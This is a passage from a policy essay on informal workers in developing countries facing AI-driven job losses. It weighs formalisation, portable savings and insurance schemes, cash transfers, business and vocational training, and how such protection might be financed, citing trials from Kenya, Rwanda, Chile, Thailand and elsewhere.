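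The cost of each registration in Benin suggests that the smallest businesses would yield little tax, although the potential gain from registration looks large because, as the ILO's *Enterprises, supply chains and the transition to formality* (2026) reports, about 80 percent of enterprises are informal. The ILO's case for formalization is stronger for employees and for the larger informal firms that hire them.

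Organisations of informal workers accept formalisation but dispute what it should involve. WIEGO's *Global Position Paper on Formalization* (2025), written with international associations of street vendors, domestic workers, home-based workers and waste pickers, objects to an ILO report that described the informal economy as a structural barrier to social justice, and blames public policy instead. Own-account workers and unpaid family helpers make up more than 61 percent of informal workers, and most of them cannot afford to take risks with a business. The paper therefore asks governments to reduce those risks before trying to raise productivity, and calls for legal recognition, social protection, secure places to work and the right to bargain collectively.

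For street vendors, the immediate risk is often losing their place to sell. StreetNet International (2025), an alliance of vendors, describes daily threats of eviction and harassment. WIEGO's *What You Need to Know About Formalization* opposes punitive enforcement, the method that worked best in Brazil. The disagreement is partly about whom policy should benefit, since the Brazilian inspections paid off for the government while the owners gained little.

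Platform companies make a third case. Tan, Grab's chief executive, sees informality as a foundation of South-East Asian economies and argues that AI can raise earnings and resilience without requiring anyone to formalise. He asks governments to measure success by how much earnings vary, how many platforms people use and whether they can get credit, instead of relying on formalisation rates. He also wants workers to keep their benefits when they move between platforms.

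The measures Tan proposes would capture real problems, but they also suit a company that lends to its drivers without employing them. WIEGO wants the law to recognise an employment relationship between platforms and their workers, which would make the companies pay more of the cost of protection. Both sides want benefits to reach people before they register a business, and they disagree mainly about who should pay.

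Economists also dispute whether employers' contributions cause informality. The Center for Global Development argues that tying benefits to payroll makes hiring expensive, so employers hire off the books or not at all. WIEGO replies that the evidence does not show that contributions are a major cause. Colombia offers a partial test because it cut payroll charges by 13.5 percent of wages after a 2012 reform. In *The Impact of Lowering the Payroll Tax on Informality in Colombia*, Fernández and Villar (2017) estimated that the cut reduced informality in the main cities by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. This suggests that contributions do affect informality, but that even a very large cut moved only a small share of workers out of it.

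The registration trials support offering protection first, because registration alone rarely raised earnings. They are a weaker test of the ILO's position, because most followed small firms for no more than two or three years and few measured what happened to employees.

### Savings and insurance that move with the worker

Most social insurance in developing countries comes with a formal job, so a bank clerk who is laid off loses her cover along with her pay. If she had an account in her own name, she would keep it when she left the bank to run a market stall. Such accounts could also cover people who never had a formal job. About 1.6 billion workers in low- and middle-income countries have no social protection, and another 400 million have benefits too small to lift them out of poverty or carry them through a job loss.

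Rwanda's EjoHeza is a voluntary savings scheme that people use by phone with their national identity number. It has no minimum contribution, which suits irregular earnings, and the government pays the running costs. After five years it had reached 3 million savers and held roughly 50 billion Rwandan francs, or about $15 a saver. The money is meant for old age, and savers normally cannot withdraw it until they are 55. Even with earlier access, $15 would replace an income of $3 a day for less than a week.

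In Chile's unemployment insurance system, 2.2 percent of a permanent employee's wages goes into the worker's own account, and the employer pays another 0.8 percent into a shared fund that tops up the benefits of people who have saved little. In *Incentive Effects of Unemployment Insurance Savings Accounts*, van Ours, Vodopivec and Reyes (2010) found signs that payments from the shared fund delayed people's return to work, but no such signs among people living on their own savings.

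The Chilean scheme covers employees with contracts, so an own-account tailor would get nothing from it. The table shows what she would have if she saved at the same rate, ignoring interest. The last column is based on the tailor in Accra who lost 23 percent of her sewing income.

| Years of saving 2.2% of earnings | Savings, in months of earnings | How long they would cover a 23% fall |
|---|---|---|
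| 1 | 0.3 | 1 month |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6 months |
| 10 | 2.6 | 11 months |

Five years of saving would therefore give her half a year to find new customers or learn another trade. That would help if her business recovers. If former clerks have moved into tailoring for good, her income would still be 23 percent lower when her savings ran out. To save faster, she would have to spend less while she was still earning.

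Thailand subsidises voluntary insurance for informal workers. When a member pays 100 baht a month, the government adds 50 baht, and the package covers some sickness, disability and death and pays a lump sum in old age. The lump sum grows by 50 baht a month, reaching 3,000 baht (about $90) after five years. Membership rose by millions in 2021, when the government paid members 5,000 baht in pandemic relief, which suggests that people join when they can see an immediate benefit. None of the Thai packages covers loss of work.

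That benefit would be hard to add for losses caused by AI. Insurance works for illness because few members are ill at once. If one tailor in fifty loses a year's income, a premium of 2 percent of income from all fifty can replace it. If competition cuts the earnings of all fifty by a quarter, there are no unaffected members to cover the losses, and the money has to come from outside the trade.

### How cash reaches people who don't receive it

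The charity GiveDirectly gave one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, used a lottery among 653 villages to measure the effects on recipients, their neighbours and local businesses. The payments were worth more than 15 percent of a year's local output in the villages that received them.

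Households that received no cash also spent more, by about as much as the recipients, mostly because they earned more from paid work. Local businesses sold more, and prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar paid out raised local output by about $2.50, with a wide margin of error. Prices probably rose so little because many businesses had time to spare. A shopkeeper who waits half the day for customers can serve more of them without hiring anyone or charging more.

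Cash reaches informal sellers because poor households buy from them. The earlier estimates by Bachas and colleagues imply that the poorest tenth of households in Rwanda would spend about 80 of an extra 100 francs informally. Suppose half of that pays for stock from elsewhere. Sellers keep 40 francs, and if they spend it in the same way, other informal sellers keep 16 of those, and so on:

40 + 16 + 6.4 + … = 40 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 67

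Informal sellers would gain about 67 francs for every 100 paid out. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the informal share of spending includes food that families grow themselves, and people save some of the money. In Mexico, where the poorest households spend about 45 of an extra 100 pesos informally, the same calculation gives about 29 pesos. Cash payments would do less for traders in a city with many supermarkets than in a Kenyan village.

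Cash transfers could replace some of the sales that informal sellers would lose if offices cut staff. In Mexico, taking 100 pesos in tax from the richest tenth and giving it to the poorest would add about 30 pesos to spending with informal sellers. A food seller outside an office block might see little of this, because the recipients would shop in their own neighbourhoods.

Cash transfers sometimes raise prices. In *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, Filmer, Friedman and colleagues report that a Philippine programme raised the price of perishable foods such as eggs and fish in remote villages where many families received cash. Stunting rose by 12 percentage points among young children in families that did not qualify for the payments. A government planning payments in remote areas could limit this harm by paying everyone or by helping traders bring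 in more food.

### Payments that last for years

A single payment may not be enough for someone whose trade has shrunk permanently. A longer Kenyan experiment gave every adult in 44 villages about $22.50 a month, with a promise to continue for 12 years. Adults in 80 other villages got the same amount for two years, those in 71 villages got about $500 at once, and those in another 100 villages got nothing.

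*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the villages after about two years. Recipients did not work less overall, but many moved from wage work into running their own businesses. The lump sum and the 12-year promise helped businesses more than the two-year payments did, although those payments added up to slightly more than the lump sum. People who expected money for 12 years often pooled it in savings clubs, where members took turns collecting enough to buy stock or equipment.

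Starting a business brought new risks. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Pandemic*, an earlier paper by Banerjee and colleagues, reports that during the pandemic, recipients of long-term cash lost the income they had gained from new businesses outside farming. These recipients still went hungry less often than people in villages without payments.

A payment of $22.50 a month would also replace roughly 70 percent of the tailor's loss, which is 115 cedis a week, or about $32 a month at the exchange rate in the Ghanaian registration trial. But if thousands of people in Accra used their payments to start small businesses, some would take up sewing and compete with her. In the villages, extra spending seems to have supported the new businesses. Payments that only made up for lost office wages would support fewer of them.

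### What training adds

McKenzie (2021), in *Small Business Training to Improve Management Practices in Developing Countries*, pooled the results of many trials and found that business training raised sales by about 5 percent and profits by about 10 percent on average. A 10 percent gain on the tailor's reduced income of 385 cedis a week would recover about a third of her loss.

*Teaching Personal Initiative Beats Traditional Training in Boosting Small Business in West Africa* (Campos et al., 2017) compared two courses among 1,500 very small businesses in Togo. A standard course in accounting and marketing raised profits by about 11 percent, though that gain could be due to chance. A course that taught owners to look for opportunities, plan ahead and persist after setbacks raised them by 30 percent. Owners with more of these habits might also make better use of an AI adviser, whose suggestions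 the weaker Kenyan owners could not choose between, but nobody seems to have tested the training and the adviser together.

*Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie and Puerto, 2021) reports on a trial in Kenya in which researchers chose some markets at random for training, then some of the women in each. Three years later, trained traders earned more, and untrained traders in the same markets had not lost sales. The markets seem to have attracted more customers.

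Training people for a new job has a poorer record. McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, found that vocational courses put about two extra people into work for every hundred offered a place, at a cost of $17,000 to $60,000 per extra job. Some courses do much better. In Uganda, six months of vocational training raised young people's earnings by 34 percent, while paying firms to train them on the job raised earnings by 20 percent, according to *Tackling Youth Unemployment* (Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020). The vocational trainees could change jobs more easily because other employers recognised their skills and certificates.

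A training course helps a laid-off clerk less if ten thousand others take it too. Most of these trials trained a small share of the local workforce, so they could not show how electricians' pay would change if all of a city's clerks retrained as electricians. Training also tends not to reach the people who need it most. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, points out that low-skilled, older and displaced workers are less likely to take part.

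Nigeria's main digital skills programme aims to train 3 million people and has had over 135,000 participants. Alayande suggests adding a track for informal workers, and finds that the AI strategies of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa contain no concrete measures for the informal sector. A course for traders would need to teach different skills, such as checking a chatbot's advice against last month's takings.

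*Tackling Psychosocial and Capital Constraints to Alleviate Poverty* (Bossuroy, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) studied very poor women in Niger who already received regular cash transfers. Coaching, savings groups and business training raised their incomes further when combined with a lump sum, with life-skills and community sessions, or with both. The versions that included those sessions gave the best value for money. Cheap additions to a cash programme may therefore achieve more than a separate training scheme.

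### Who would pay

Spending on social protection is 6.4 percent of national income in upper-middle-income countries, 3.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 1.6 percent in low-income ones. The sums below are for an illustrative low-income country with 40 million people, half of them adults, and a national income of $850 a person. The last two rows are based on a million people paying a foreign company $20 a month for AI, which is a high estimate for a country this poor.

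| Spending or tax | $ million a year | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Social protection now | 544 | 1.6% |
| Extra needed to reach 3.7% | 714 | 2.1% |
| $22.50 a month for every adult | 5,400 | 15.9% |
| $22.50 a month for a fifth of adults | 1,080 | 3.2% |
| 3% tax on the AI company's local sales | 7 | 0.02% |
| 16% value-added tax on the same sales | 38 | 0.1% |

A country like this could not pay every adult the Kenyan amount, and taxing the foreign supplier would barely help. Kenya already taxes foreign digital companies at the equivalent of 3 percent of their local sales. Many countries also charge value-added tax on imported digital services, though customers probably pay much of it. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax the companies themselves, and India scrapped its levy on online advertising in 2025.

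Local firms that save money by using AI are easier to tax, but the government loses the tax that the replaced staff used to pay. Suppose a bank replaces clerks who cost $1 million a year with software that costs $100,000. Its profit rises by $900,000, and a 25 percent profit tax brings in $225,000. If income tax and social contributions had taken 20 percent of the clerks' cost, the government loses $200,000 and gains only $25,000 overall. It would lose revenue overall if the bank passed the saving on to customers, moved its profits abroad or bought the software from an affiliate at an inflated price.

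Platforms can also help fund cover for gig workers. India's social security code, in force since November 2025, requires them to contribute 1 to 2 percent of their turnover. For the average Indonesian motorcycle driver, 2 percent of fares over 300 working days would come to about $53 a year. If turnover meant only the platform's commission, at the old rate of 20 percent of fares, the contribution would be about $11.

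Broad consumption taxes raise much more, and they take less from poor households than people often assume. Unregistered sellers do not charge value-added tax, and the poorest tenth of Rwandan households do only about 10 percent of their spending in formal shops. A 15 percent tax in those shops would cost them at most about 1.5 percent of their budget, compared with 4.5 percent for the richest tenth. If the revenue funded equal cash payments, poor households would receive much more than they paid in tax. Ghana already funds its national health insurance partly through a 2.5 percent levy on goods and services, so members do not need a formal employer.

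Governments could also redirect subsidies. *Detox Development* (Damania, Balseca and colleagues, 2023) gives a widely quoted estimate that the world's subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing equal 8 percent of global income, several times what low-income countries spend on social protection. Most of that is the estimated cost of pollution and other damage that polluters do not pay for. Direct subsidies come to about $1.25 trillion, or a little over 1 percent of global income. Cutting them would free substantial money in some countries, but it would also raise the price of fuel for the tailor's minibus driver.

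Three groups stand to lose if governments separate benefits from formal jobs, according to the Center for Global Development. Public-sector unions have better pensions and severance terms than any universal scheme would offer. Other formal workers have paid contributions for years and expect the benefits they paid for. Social insurance offices depend on collecting from employers. All three groups are organised, while informal workers have less influence and would each gain only a little. New taxes can provoke a much wider backlash, as in Kenya in 2024, when the government withdrew a tax bill after deadly protests.

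Some countries have overcome such opposition. The think tank points to Brazil's Bolsa Família, which pays poor families out of general taxation, to the expansion of Indonesia's social security agency and to Rwanda's health insurance, which covers nearly everyone. AI could weaken the opposition further. Bank clerks who feel secure have little reason to support benefits for market traders, but if they expected to lose their jobs, they might want benefits they could take with them.
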